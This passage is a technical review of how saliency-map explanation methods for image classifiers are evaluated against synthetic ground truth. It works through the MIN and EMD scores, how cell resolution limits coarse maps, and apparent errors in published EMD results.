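Zhang and colleagues showed in a small experiment that a network can ignore even a whole object. They trained a network on two images, one for each class. The first had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network classified both correctly. They then made two versions of each image, one with only the central object and one with only the edge object. The network classified all the edge objects correctly but only half of the central ones, which is no better than guessing.

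With only two training images, the network didn't need to learn about both objects. The random positions and counts in AIXI rule out such an easy shortcut, so although the experiment shows that accuracy doesn't prove a network has learned about both objects, it doesn't show that the AIXI networks ignored anything.

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that if an explanation disagrees with a synthetic ground truth, either the explanation is wrong or the network learned something other than what the designers intended, and the score is the same in both cases.

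Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the weights of a 17-layer network by hand instead of training it. The network counts the pixels of each colour in an image and reports the most common one. Every pixel of a coloured patch therefore matters equally, so a map spread evenly over the patches is correct by design. Grad-CAM found most of the pixels that supported the answer, but enlarging its map blurred it and put some of the colour in the wrong place. Grad-CAM still passed their test, although they had first smoothed the ground truth to be fair to coarse methods. The drawback is that a hand-built network that counts colours may behave quite differently from a trained one.

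### Measuring importance by removing parts

Miró-Nicolau has since criticised the formula-based method as well. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) faults an earlier image method for relying on global instead of local importance, meaning that the method uses the same weights for every image. The paper cites the journal version of the TXUXI comparison, so the criticism applies to the TXUXI datasets and the AIXI method behind them.

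The image with two circles and one square shows what can go wrong. This is how much the label falls when one shape disappears:

| Shape removed | Value in the ground-truth map | Fall in the label, simplest formula | Fall in the label, sine formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two circles | 0.55 | 0.275 | 0.161 |
| The square | 0.27 | 0.135 | 0.191 |

With the simplest formula, a circle matters about twice as much as the square, and the map correctly shows the circles twice as bright as the square. With the sine formula, the second circle adds little, so removing the square has a bigger effect than removing a circle, but the map still shows the circles twice as bright.

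The 2026 replacement measures importance separately for each image. The researchers remove one part, run the network again and take the difference:

importance of a part = score for the full image − score without the part

The result depends on what the network does, including any mistakes it makes, so the method doesn't require a nearly perfect network. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) introduced the method in *FunnyBirds*, a dataset of computer-drawn birds with 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Some training images show birds with missing parts, such as a beak, which addresses the usual objection that altered test images are unlike the ones the network was trained on.

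Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti turned these birds into white silhouettes on black. Without their colours, three species became indistinguishable from others, which left 47 species. They trained the final layers of a ResNet-50 to tell these apart, and it did so fairly well, with a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. They then compared six explanation methods with the measured importance of the parts.

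DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, two backpropagation methods, had the highest average MIN at 0.38, just ahead of the plain gradient. RISE and KernelSHAP averaged 0.34 and LIME 0.29. Scores varied widely between images. The standard deviation for the three backpropagation methods was about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, so most images must have scored close to 0 or close to 1.

The order almost reversed under a different score, which measures how well a map separates relevant pixels from random ones, with 0.5 meaning no separation. LIME scored 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the backpropagation methods scored between 0.50 and 0.56. The researchers explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into segments, which separates the bird from the background, but then fail to identify the parts of the bird that matter. None of the six methods was a CAM method, so there is not yet any evidence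 from the improved ground truth about coarse maps on these silhouettes.

Removing parts still gives all the pixels of a wing the same value, so the problem of outlines and corners remains. Removing parts one at a time can also underestimate the importance of parts that do the same job. In the sine formula example, removing either circle alone lowers the label by 0.161, but removing both lowers it by 0.55. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measurement assumes a simplified network that handles each part separately, which real networks need not do.

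One of the tests allows more than one right answer. The parts can be combined in 2,592 ways, but only 50 of these combinations are species, so a few parts may be enough to identify a bird. The test accepts any such set of parts and compares the explanation with the set it matches best.

Hesse and colleagues did include Grad-CAM, and they added up the map's values within each part, so a method's score didn't depend on where it placed the evidence within a part such as a wing. Even so, Grad-CAM and RISE tended to miss relevant parts more than finer methods did. The researchers suggest this could be because the parts are fairly small. If so, the low scores may reflect the maps' resolution more than a failure to identify the evidence.

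### Other designs

Some datasets simply treat the whole object as the correct answer, and differ in what surrounds it. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures, like Tetris pieces, in 64×64-pixel images. The 2026 dataset by Domeniconi and colleagues has coloured shapes on crowded scenes.

| Dataset | What determines the label | Ground-truth map |
|---|---|---|
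| AIXI and TXUXI | A formula applied to the number of shapes | The formula's weights, spread over each shape |
| FunnyBirds | The combination of five body parts | The measured effect of removing each part |
| XAI-TRIS | Which figure appears or, in one version, whether two figures are both light, both dark or one of each | All pixels of the figures |
| Bologna shapes | The kind of shape, and whether it is filled or empty | The shape |

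Clark and colleagues recognise that a network may use only some of a figure's pixels, and they count an explanation that marks only those pixels as correct as one that marks the whole figure. So besides a version of EMD, they report the share of a map's total that falls inside the figure. The faithful outline of the 30-pixel square would get a perfect 1 for this share, and the 42-pixel blob would get 0.51. But a map whose only bright pixel is anywhere in the figure would also get 1.

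They also tested a Laplace filter, a standard way to find edges in an image, which produces the same map whatever the network does. In several tests with smooth, cloudy backgrounds, it outscored nearly all the explanation methods. In any comparison of sharp and coarse maps on images of clear shapes, a method could therefore score well by tracing edges that the network never used.

XAI-TRIS differs from the other datasets in which pixels count as a correct explanation. In its cloudy backgrounds, neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so a network can use the pixels beside a figure to estimate the background behind it and subtract that estimate, which makes the figure easier to detect. Statisticians call such pixels suppressor variables. They carry no information about the label on their own, but they help the network use the pixels that do. Clark and colleagues count marking them as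 an error because they want explanations to show what is related to the label. A faithful map should mark them if the network uses them, so it can score low on these images.

Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the pixels that distinguish an object's class from the rest of the object. They drew artificial cells, some of which differ only in border colour. Their ground-truth map assigns 0.9 to the distinguishing feature and 0.4 to the rest of the cell. This is closer than a uniform map to what a network needs to tell the classes apart, but Tjoa and Guan chose the two values themselves and admit that there may be no single correct way to define such a map.

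The Bologna dataset makes some shortcuts harder. Filled and empty shapes belong to different classes, so a network can't rely on the outer outline alone. The training and test images have different backgrounds, so it can't rely on memorised backgrounds either. Domeniconi and colleagues inferred from the networks' accuracy that the networks used the shapes, which they call a reasonable assumption but didn't measure. They used the dataset mainly to find out which scores for real images, including their own ARCC, can be trusted.

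The test images include very small shapes by design, which are difficult for coarse maps. In an image of 224×224 pixels, a square 10 pixels wide covers 100 pixels, while one cell of a 7×7 grid covers 1,024. Even if a map highlighted only the correct cell, about 90% of its total would fall outside the square. The map would score poorly because of its resolution, even though it highlighted the best cell available.

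## Computing MIN and EMD and knowing what each rewards

A program can score any saliency map of a test image by comparing it with the image's ground-truth map. MIN is the share of the saliency map's total that is already in the right place. EMD is the work needed to move the rest there. The two scores can rank the same maps in opposite orders, and large grid cells lower MIN far more than they worsen EMD.

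### From two maps to two numbers

The procedure is the same for both scores until the fourth step:

1. Enlarge the saliency map to the size of the ground-truth map.
2. Replace every negative value with zero.
3. Divide each map by its own sum, so that its values add up to 1 (unit-mass normalisation). The "mass" of a region is then its share of the map's total.
4. Compute MIN or EMD.
5. Repeat this for every test image and average the results.

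Call the normalised saliency map P and the normalised ground-truth map Q. MIN takes the smaller of the two values at each pixel i and adds them up:

MIN = Σ min(Pᵢ, Qᵢ)

The result is 1 if the maps are identical and 0 if they share no pixels. The smaller of two numbers a and b always equals ½(a + b) − ½|a − b|. The values of P add up to 1, and so do the values of Q, so adding this expression over all pixels gives another form of the same score:

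MIN = 1 − ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

The ½ is there because the sum counts misplaced mass twice, once where there is too much and once where there is too little. So 1 − MIN is the share of the mass in the wrong place.

For EMD, imagine P as heaps of earth and Q as holes with the same total volume. A transport plan f(i, j) lists how much earth to carry from each pixel i to each pixel j, and the work is the amount carried times the distance d(i, j). EMD is the work under the cheapest plan that removes all the heaps and fills all the holes, divided by the largest distance in the image:

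EMD = min Σ f(i, j) × d(i, j) / d_max

The largest distance in a 128×128-pixel image is the diagonal, about 180 pixels. The best EMD score is 0. A score of 1 would require all the map's mass to be in one corner and the whole correct answer in the opposite corner. Multiplying EMD by 180 gives the average distance in pixels that the mass has to move.

Mass that is already in the right place can stay there, so only the misplaced share travels. Together, the two scores therefore show how far away the mistakes are:

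average distance of misplaced mass = EMD × d_max / (1 − MIN)

Handling negative values differently can change the scores a lot. Suppose the correct region is a 10×10 square, and a map has the value 1 on that square, −1 at one background pixel and 0 everywhere else. Replacing the negative value with zero gives a MIN of 1. Taking absolute values, as Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) do in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, gives 0.99. Min–max scaling, which software often applies before displaying a map, raises the zeros to half the value of the square. MIN then falls to 0.012, because the background has about 160 times as many pixels as the square.

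A class activation map is zero everywhere after ReLU if every cell counted against the class. Such a map cannot be normalized, because its sum is zero. The researcher has to either give it a MIN of 0 or leave it out, and leaving it out makes the method that produced it look better than it is.

### Borrowed from eye tracking

Both scores were in use before researchers applied them to classifiers. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) traces them to programs that search for similar images. Researchers then adopted them for studying human gaze, where a "saliency map" predicts where people will look in a picture. *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (Judd, Durand and Torralba, 2012) tested ten prediction programs against recordings of 39 people looking at 300 photographs. It used three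 scores, including EMD and MIN (there called "similarity").

The correct answer in gaze research is a blurry map. Bylinskii and colleagues turned each point recorded by an eye tracker into a bell-shaped blob with a standard deviation of about 35 pixels. Judd and colleagues found that programs with blurrier maps did well, and that adding the right amount of blur improved the others. MIN is especially sensitive to the amount of blur. Two bell-shaped blobs with the same centre, one twice as wide as the other, have a MIN of only 0.53.

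Test images for explanations usually have sharp-edged shapes as the correct answer, so the same formula now favours sharp maps. In both fields, the score depends partly on whether the map's blur matches the reference's, which is separate from whether the map is in the right place.

Typical scores don't carry over either. In the gaze data of Bylinskii and colleagues, a map with the same value everywhere had a MIN of 0.33, because people's gaze covers much of a photograph. If the correct answer is a 10×10 square in a 128×128 image, the same uniform map has a MIN of 0.006.

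Bylinskii and colleagues also compared two simple predictions, a central blob that was the same for every photograph and a map of where a single person had looked. The central blob had the better MIN (0.45 against 0.38), but the single person's map had the better EMD (3.48 against 3.72). These EMDs are above 1 because the researchers did not divide by the largest distance. The single person's map was sparse, so it missed many of the places where other people looked, but its mass was close to them.

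Miró-Nicolau and colleagues based their choice of scores on *Saliency and Human Fixations*, in which Riche, Duvinage and colleagues (2013) ranked 12 gaze-prediction programs with 12 scores. Five of the scores, including MIN, produced almost the same ranking. Riche and colleagues recommended using one of these five together with two other scores. EMD was not among the scores they recommended.

Bylinskii and colleagues found that EMD ranked gaze-prediction programs much as other scores did, but this is weak evidence against using EMD on explanations. They suggest that the rankings were similar partly because the programs mostly missed targets completely rather than misplacing them slightly. Class activation maps often have the right region but the wrong edges, and scores that include distance can differ most from those that don't on errors of this kind.

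Others have applied the gaze scores to classifiers without using constructed images. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Interpretability with Intrinsic Interpretability*, Amorim, Abreu and colleagues (2023) used ten scores, including MIN but not EMD, on networks that detect cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. They compared the explanations with the map that a prototypical-parts network produces as part of its own classification. But that network was not the one they were explaining, and the two may have used different evidence, so a low MIN in their study does not necessarily mean that an explanation was wrong.

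### Seven maps of one square

A small example shows what each score rewards. The correct answer is a 10×10 square in the centre of a 128×128 image, so each of its 100 pixels has the value 0.01 after normalisation. "Haze" here means mass spread evenly over the whole image.

| Saliency map | MIN | EMD | Average distance of misplaced mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left half of the square only | 0.50 | 0.014 | 5 pixels |
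| One pixel at the centre of the square | 0.01 | 0.021 | 4 pixels |
| 90% of the mass on the square, 10% haze | 0.90 | 0.025 | 45 pixels |
| A 10×10 square shifted sideways by 10 pixels | 0 | 0.056 | 10 pixels |
| A uniform 40×40 blob, centred on the square | 0.0625 | 0.064 | 12 pixels |
| 10% of the mass on the square, 90% haze | 0.11 | 0.23 | 45 pixels |
| Haze only | 0.006 | 0.25 | 45 pixels |

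The blob has 1,600 pixels, each with a value of 1/1,600. A hundred of them lie on the square, so MIN is 100/1,600 = 0.0625. For EMD, the plan that moves mass the least total distance shrinks the blob towards its centre until it is a quarter as wide, which moves each bit of mass three quarters of the way to the centre. Points in a uniform square are on average 0.383 times its width from the centre, or 15.3 pixels for this blob. Three quarters of that is 11.5 pixels, so EMD is 11.5/180, or about 0.064.

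The same calculation applies to the haze. Shrinking a 128×128 square to 10×10 moves the mass by 0.383 × (128 − 10) ≈ 45 pixels on average. If only 10% of the mass is haze, the average over all the mass is 4.5 pixels and the EMD is 0.025. If 90% is haze, the average is 40.6 pixels and the EMD is 0.23.

MIN does not measure distance. The shifted square touches the edge of the correct one and scores 0, and it would still score 0 if it were 50 pixels away. EMD would rise from 0.056 to 0.28 as the distance grew from 10 to 50 pixels.

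EMD penalizes omissions near the object only slightly. The map with only half of the square has the best EMD in the table, and the map with a single bright pixel scores better than the one with 90% of its mass in exactly the right place. Bylinskii and colleagues demonstrated this on real gaze maps by deleting a random 75% of the brighter pixels. MIN fell from 1 to 0.45, which is 82% of the way to the score of a uniform map. EMD moved only 17% of the way to its uniform-map score, because the remaining pixels were close to the deleted ones.

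They also describe MIN as more sensitive to missing pixels than to extra ones. This is true when errors are counted in pixels, since leaving out 50 of the square's 100 pixels gives a MIN of 0.5, while adding 50 wrong pixels gives 100/150, or 0.67. But the two errors lower MIN equally when they change the map's area by the same factor. A map that covers half the square scores 0.5, as does a map that covers the whole square and an equal area outside it.

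Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that MIN is sensitive to noise, meaning small values in places that should be empty, and that EMD depends on the brightest regions instead. The example supports this only when the noise has little mass. With 90% haze, EMD is three and a half times as bad as for the blob, even though MIN is better. Haze makes EMD worse because so much of it is far from the object.

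The mass of the noise is also hard to judge by eye. In the map with 90% haze, the background contains nine tenths of the mass because it has so many pixels. But each background pixel is only about 5% as bright as the square, so most people would see a clean map with a bright square in the middle.

A map that marks nothing correctly can get a better EMD than one that is partly right. Suppose the right answer is three equally important dots in a triangle with sides of 60 pixels. A map that marks only one of the dots has a MIN of 0.33 and an EMD of 0.22. A map that marks only the empty point in the middle has a MIN of 0 and a better EMD of 0.19. Bylinskii and colleagues call this hedging. A class activation map with one blob between several shapes could get a better EMD for the same reason.

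EMD also depends on the position of the object. A map of pure haze has an EMD of 0.25 when the square is in the centre and 0.50 when it is in a corner, because the mass has to move further. For a centred square, the worst possible map, with all its mass in one corner of the image, has an EMD of only about 0.50. A map with no information at all therefore gets 0.25 when the square is centred, which could be mistaken for a good result on a scale from 0 to 1.

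No single map is best on every score, so Kummerer (2018) proposes deriving a separate map for each score from the same gaze prediction. This doesn't work for explaining a classifier, because the user sees only one map. A comparison of explanation methods therefore depends on which score the researcher picks.

### The most a coarse map can score

If each grid cell covers a square block s pixels wide, a cell with value g adds g × s² to the sum of the enlarged map. This is true whether the software copies the value across the block or interpolates between cells, because interpolation moves some of the value into neighbouring blocks without changing the total.

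If the brightest cell has the value g, no pixel in the enlarged map can be brighter than g, and the map's sum is at least g × s². After the map is divided by its sum, no pixel can therefore exceed 1/s². An object with an area of A pixels can hold at most A/s² of the map's mass, so

MIN ≤ A / s²

For a 10×10 object and 32×32 cells, the highest possible MIN is 100/1,024, or about 0.10, however faithful the map is.

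| Width of a cell | Grid in a 128×128 image | Highest possible MIN for a 10×10 object | For a 30×30 object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 4×4 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 16 pixels | 8×8 | 0.39 | 1 |
| 8 pixels | 16×16 | 1 | 1 |

A value of 1 in the table means only that this argument sets no limit. A map can reach 1 only if the object's edges line up with the cells.

Real maps usually fall short of the limit. If the 10×10 object is in the exact middle of a 32-pixel cell, copying the cell's value gives the full 0.098, but bilinear interpolation spreads the mass more widely and gives 0.083. If the object sits where four cells meet, as a centred object does on a 4×4 grid, the best score is 0.024 with either kind of enlargement. The same method can therefore get a MIN four times as high on one image as on another because of the object's position alone.

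Adding objects in separate cells doesn't raise the limit, because the map has to divide its mass among the cells. The limit therefore depends on the area of one object, not their total area. The limit can be higher at the border of the image because some software places the outermost grid points on the edge. A border cell then spreads its value over half the usual area, and a corner cell over a quarter.

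Because of this limit, MIN can rank an unfaithful map above a faithful one. Suppose one method has 32-pixel cells and puts all its mass on the one cell that contains the object. Another method has a value for every pixel, but puts only a fifth of its mass on the object and spreads the rest evenly over the image as noise. The coarse map has a MIN of at most 0.10, and the fine map has about 0.20. EMD ranks the coarse map higher, with a distance of about 0.05 if the object is in the middle of the cell, compared with about 0.2 for the fine map.

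Resolution also affects EMD, but much less, because most of the surplus mass in a cell is only a few pixels from the object. The effect is even smaller in larger images because the formula divides by the image diagonal. The same cell and object have an EMD of 0.047 in a 128×128 image and 0.027 in a 224×224 image.

To check whether a coarse method found the right place, a researcher can average all the maps, including the ground-truth map, over the same 32×32 blocks before computing MIN. A map that gives all its mass to the right cell then scores 1, but a fine method no longer gets credit for its detail. Computing MIN both ways would show how much of a low score is due to resolution and how much to picking the wrong cells.

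A low MIN has a different cause when a map is sharp but incomplete. If a network recognises a 30-pixel square by its outline, a map that faithfully shows the outline has a MIN of 0.13, compared with 0.51 for a 42-pixel blob. In a 128×128 image, their EMDs are almost the same, about 0.029 and 0.026, so EMD reduces the blob's unfair advantage but doesn't remove it. Clark and colleagues compared several ways of marking a figure and found that an outline had the worst EMD, even worse than marking just part of the figure.

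### A penalty for unequal totals

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues print a longer formula for EMD in both of their 2023 papers. It has an extra term for maps whose sums differ:

EMD = min Σ f(i, j) × d(i, j) + |ΣP − ΣQ| × d_max

In this version, the plan moves only as much mass as the smaller map contains. Each leftover unit is penalized as if it had moved across the whole diagonal. If both maps have unit mass, nothing is left over and the penalty is zero.

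The 2023 papers print the total amount moved as min(ΣP − ΣQ), with a minus sign where there should be a comma, as Riche and colleagues did ten years earlier. The correct expression is min(ΣP, ΣQ), the smaller of the two sums, as Bylinskii and colleagues print it. Taken literally, the version with the minus sign would make the total amount moved between two maps of unit mass 1 − 1 = 0, and every saliency map would get a perfect score. The published scores are not all zero, so this is evidently a printing error and not what the software computed.

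The penalty matters more. Suppose someone skips the unit-mass normalisation and scales each map so that its brightest pixel is 1. The correct 10×10 square then sums to 100, and a 40×40 blob at full brightness sums to 1,600. The blob already has 100 units in the right place, so moving them adds nothing to the EMD, but the penalty applies to the other 1,500.

The next table compares this version with the normalised one. Distances are again fractions of the diagonal. Unnormalised costs can reach the number of pixels (16,384), so the table shows them divided by that number, on a scale from 0 to 1.

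| Saliency map | EMD with penalty, not normalised | EMD with unit mass |
|---|---|---|
| A 10×10 square shifted by 10 pixels | 0.0003 | 0.056 |
| One bright pixel in the corner of the image | 0.006 | 0.50 |
| A 40×40 blob on the square | 0.092 | 0.064 |
| The correct square on a background 10% as bright | 0.099 | 0.24 |
| Every pixel at full brightness | 0.99 | 0.25 |

Without normalisation, EMD mostly measures how much of the image is lit. A single bright pixel in the wrong corner gets an almost perfect score and beats a blob that covers the correct square. This version of EMD therefore favours sparse maps over broad ones, regardless of where the bright pixels are. For this reason alone, speckled gradient maps could easily score better than smooth class activation maps.

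Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their maps as probability distributions, which implies unit mass, and give 1 as the worst possible EMD. With unit mass, 1 is the maximum only if the software divides the distances by the image diagonal, and the printed formula has no such division. Readers interpreting a published EMD should therefore look for this normalisation in the code, or check whether the scores are possible with it. For example, a normalised EMD above about 0.5 is impossible for a small object in the centre of the image.

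### Other scores with similar names

For their Tetris-like figures, Clark and colleagues divide the work by the largest distance and subtract the result from 1, so 1 is the best score. They still call this EMD. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use the same version in *EXACT*, a proposed online platform that would score explanation methods automatically. Gjølbye and colleagues test their method on the same figures but leave out the subtraction, so 0 is the best score. An EMD of 0.94 in either of the first two papers therefore corresponds to 0.06 in the third, even though Stefan Haufe is an author of all three.

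Gjølbye and colleagues also report the importance mass error, which is the share of the map's mass that lies outside the ground-truth region:

importance mass error = 1 − mass inside the region

They take absolute values first, and 0 is the best score. Clark and colleagues report the share inside the figure, called "importance mass accuracy". The two scores add up to 1 when both papers treat negative values the same way.

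Neither score penalises a map for leaving out relevant pixels, which helps sharp, incomplete maps but not coarse ones. When a cell is larger than the object, the enlarged map is no brighter than the ground truth at every pixel of the object. MIN takes the smaller value at each pixel, so it equals the saliency map's mass inside the region. Resolution therefore limits that mass just as it limits MIN.

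The papers also differ in their settings for each method. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used the defaults, while Gjølbye and colleagues searched for the settings that gave the lowest EMD on separate images with known ground truth. The scores from Gjølbye and colleagues are therefore closer to the best each method can do, but someone explaining real photographs has no ground truth to tune with and may get worse results.

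### The cost of computing EMD

MIN needs one comparison per pixel, which a computer can do almost instantly. EMD requires a search over all the ways of moving mass between pixels, and a 128×128 image has 16,384 × 16,384, or about 268 million, pairs of pixels.

Bylinskii and colleagues saved time by first shrinking both maps to 1/32 of their width and height, which turns a 1,024×768-pixel photograph into a 32×24 grid. EMD was still the slowest of the eight scores they studied. Shrinking also hides errors smaller than the new cells. A 128×128 test image shrunk by the same factor would become a 4×4 grid, and a map highlighting the 32-pixel cell that contained the whole 10×10 object would match the ground truth exactly. The EMD would be 0 instead of about 0.05, so anyone comparing coarse maps with fine ones needs to know whether the maps were shrunk before scoring.

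## Reading the scores of thirteen methods

In 2023, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues scored thirteen explanation methods with MIN and EMD and concluded that backpropagation methods are more faithful than class activation maps. The version published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2024 keeps that conclusion. The MIN scores mostly support the ranking, but the EMD scores probably don't measure distance. The method with the best scores may also do well partly because it traces outlines.

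Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network separately on each of the three TXUXI datasets, and it predicted the labels almost perfectly each time. The datasets differ only in the background behind the shapes: black and white lines, wood or varied textures.

Six of the thirteen methods use backpropagation: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added. LIME, SHAP and RISE are occlusion methods. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are class activation methods, and Score-CAM and SIDU combine occlusion with class activation by using feature maps to decide which parts of the image to hide. The researchers left out the original CAM because it would have required changing the network and retraining it. They ran every method with its default settings.

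These are the average scores of six of the methods. A low EMD and a high MIN are good.

| Method | Lines: EMD | Lines: MIN | Wood: EMD | Wood: MIN | Varied textures: EMD | Varied textures: MIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.313 | 0.029 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| Score-CAM | 0.257 | 0.075 | 0.370 | 0.030 | 0.339 | 0.034 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.068 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
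| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.032 | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.823 | 0.017 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.387 | 0.010 | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Grad-CAM++ scored much like Score-CAM. The plain gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had EMDs between 0.030 and 0.075 on all three datasets. SmoothGrad did far worse than the other backpropagation methods, with EMDs between 0.249 and 0.322. The paper also lists each method's rank, but some ranks are wrong. On the wood background, for example, it ranks SmoothGrad fourth on MIN, although its score of 0.020 is the ninth best.

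All the MIN scores are low. Even LRP's 0.099, the best on the line pattern, means about 90% of the map's mass was in the wrong place. How much better this is than chance is unclear, because the paper doesn't report the score of a uniform map, which has the same value everywhere. That score would roughly equal the share of the image that the shapes cover, but the paper doesn't report that share either. If the shapes cover 3% of a typical image, Grad-CAM's score of 0.038 on the varied textures is barely better than that of a uniform map.

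### Where the two scores disagree

On the line pattern, Grad-CAM came second on MIN but sixth on EMD, while guided backpropagation came first on EMD but seventh on MIN. The two scores agree more closely on the other two datasets. Their rank correlation is 0.69 on the lines, 0.83 on the wood and 0.85 on the varied textures, where 1 means they put the methods in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. On both the wood and the varied textures, the same five backpropagation methods take the top five places on each score, so Grad-CAM's good result on MIN is specific to the line pattern.

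Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the disagreement to noise. They think backpropagation methods scatter small values over the background because the white lines have the highest possible brightness. In their view, MIN penalises these values, while EMD ignores them and depends on the brightest regions.

The first half of this explanation fits the scores. When every image has a different background, training encourages the network to ignore backgrounds, which should reduce noise. Guided backpropagation's MIN was about four times as high on the varied textures as on the lines (0.245 against 0.060), and the plain gradient's was about twice as high (0.119 against 0.061). But the researchers trained only one network on each dataset, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

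The second half is harder to accept. The example of the 10×10 square showed that a normalised EMD does penalise haze that holds most of a map's mass, so if guided backpropagation's maps were as noisy as its MIN suggests, its EMD should have been much worse than 0.035.

The explanation for the occlusion methods' low scores also has a problem. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that hiding parts of an image creates pictures unlike those in the training set, and that these methods measure how a change would alter the output, not what produced it. But the second reason would apply equally to the version of LIME they used to check their ground truth. That version, which hid whole shapes, got EMDs no higher than 0.086 with trained networks, while ordinary LIME got 0.387 to 0.460 in the comparison.

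The earlier images had plain backgrounds, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an occlusion method can evidently do well when it hides the right things. The researchers say these methods need extensive tuning, such as adjusting the size of the hidden area and the value that replaces it. The low scores are therefore better evidence against the default settings than against occlusion.

### EMD scores that are too high

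On the line pattern, RISE had an average EMD of 0.913 and SIDU 0.908. Both scored about 0.82 on the wood. For RISE, an average of 0.913 with a standard deviation of only 0.014 would require almost every image to have nearly all of the map's mass in one corner and the correct answer in the opposite corner.

That is impossible if the shapes are in random positions and EMD measures distance on a scale where the image's diagonal is 1. The worst possible map puts all its mass in the corner farthest from the shapes. For one small shape that is equally likely to be anywhere in the image, that corner is on average 0.76 of a diagonal away. With several shapes the average is no higher, since a corner far from one shape tends to be closer to another. So even a method that always produced the worst map would score about 0.76 at most.

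RISE is designed to produce correct maps, but they are usually diffuse. It hides random parts of the image many times, weights each mask by the network's output and averages the masks. If the output barely changes from mask to mask, the average is almost the same everywhere. A uniform map can't have an EMD above 0.54, wherever the shapes are. Dividing distances by the width of the image instead of its diagonal would raise this limit only to 0.77.

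Two mistakes could produce such high scores. One is skipping the unit-mass normalisation, which lets the penalty for unequal totals dominate the EMD. If each map has a peak of 1 and the software divides the EMD by the number of pixels, a nearly uniform map with an average brightness of 0.92 gets a penalty of 0.91 against a ground-truth map with an average of 0.01.

The other possible mistake is to compare pixel values without their positions. A one-dimensional version of EMD takes two lists of numbers, sorts each list and averages the differences between the numbers at the same rank. If a programmer turns each map into a list of pixel values and uses this version, the result doesn't depend on where anything is. A map that shows the correct square in the wrong corner gets a perfect 0. A map much brighter than the ground truth gets roughly the difference in average brightness, as it does with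 the penalty.

Either mistake would also explain why EMD seemed insensitive to noise. For maps of unit mass, the two scores together give the average distance that misplaced mass has to move. For guided backpropagation on the line pattern, this is 0.035 × 180 / (1 − 0.060), or about 7 pixels. Noise spread evenly over the background would have to move at least twice as far, even if the image had six shapes in ideal positions. So if the EMD is a true distance, the low MIN cannot be due mainly to noise all over the background. It could be if the EMD is really a difference in brightness, because faint noise adds little to a map's average brightness.

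This is an inference from the published numbers. It also assumes that the software treated the two scores differently, because the MIN values look normalised. On maps scaled to a peak of 1, the smaller values, summed over hundreds of pixels, would usually total well above 1, but the highest published MIN is 0.245. The official record of the datasets, Universitat de les Illes Balears' *TeXture Under eXplainable Insights* (2025), lists a public code repository, aixi-dataset. The researchers say they have also released the trained networks, so someone could settle the matter by recomputing the scores with normalised maps.

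If the inference is correct, the EMD column mostly ranks the methods by how dark their maps are. Gradient maps tend to have a few bright pixels on a dark background, while Grad-CAM's maps have broad bright areas. Grad-CAM's 0.225 on the line pattern would mean only that its maps were on average about 0.23 brighter than the ground truth, and guided backpropagation's 0.035 would mean its maps were almost black. Neither score would measure whether the bright pixels were in the right place.

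The study's statement that backpropagation was more faithful in all three experiments relies on EMD for only one of them, the line pattern. On the wood and the varied textures, MIN alone places five backpropagation methods above every class activation method. But on the line pattern, MIN places Grad-CAM above four of those five, even though MIN is the score that penalises large grid cells most.

### Does the winner explain the network?

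Guided backpropagation had the best EMD on the lines and the varied textures, tied for the best on the wood, and had the highest MIN in the study. It works like the plain gradient, except that it also replaces negative gradients with zero at each ReLU step in the backward pass. Its maps look cleaner than plain gradient maps and often resemble line drawings of the image.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on the network it is meant to explain. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input. After each step they drew the map again and compared it with the original. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change a great deal.

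Guided backpropagation's maps did not change, even when all the weights were random, in any network or set of images that Adebayo and colleagues tried. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change, so the researchers counted both methods as passing.

A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the training set and did no better than guessing on new images. Yet guided backpropagation highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a user could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

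Other top methods in the comparison did not clearly pass either. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients map after randomising many layers. Randomising the weights had scrambled the signs of the map's values but left the outline. They saw the same effect when they multiplied the gradient by the input image, and they cite a proof that DeepLIFT and one version of LRP are equivalent to this product in certain networks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that LRP also still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of weights were randomised.

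Of the five methods at the top of the MIN ranking on the varied textures, only the plain gradient clearly passes the randomisation test. It scored 0.119 on those textures, half as much as guided backpropagation but three times as much as Grad-CAM. On the wood, it scored 0.047 and Grad-CAM scored 0.029. So the advantage of backpropagation methods on these two datasets does not come only from methods with doubtful results on the test.

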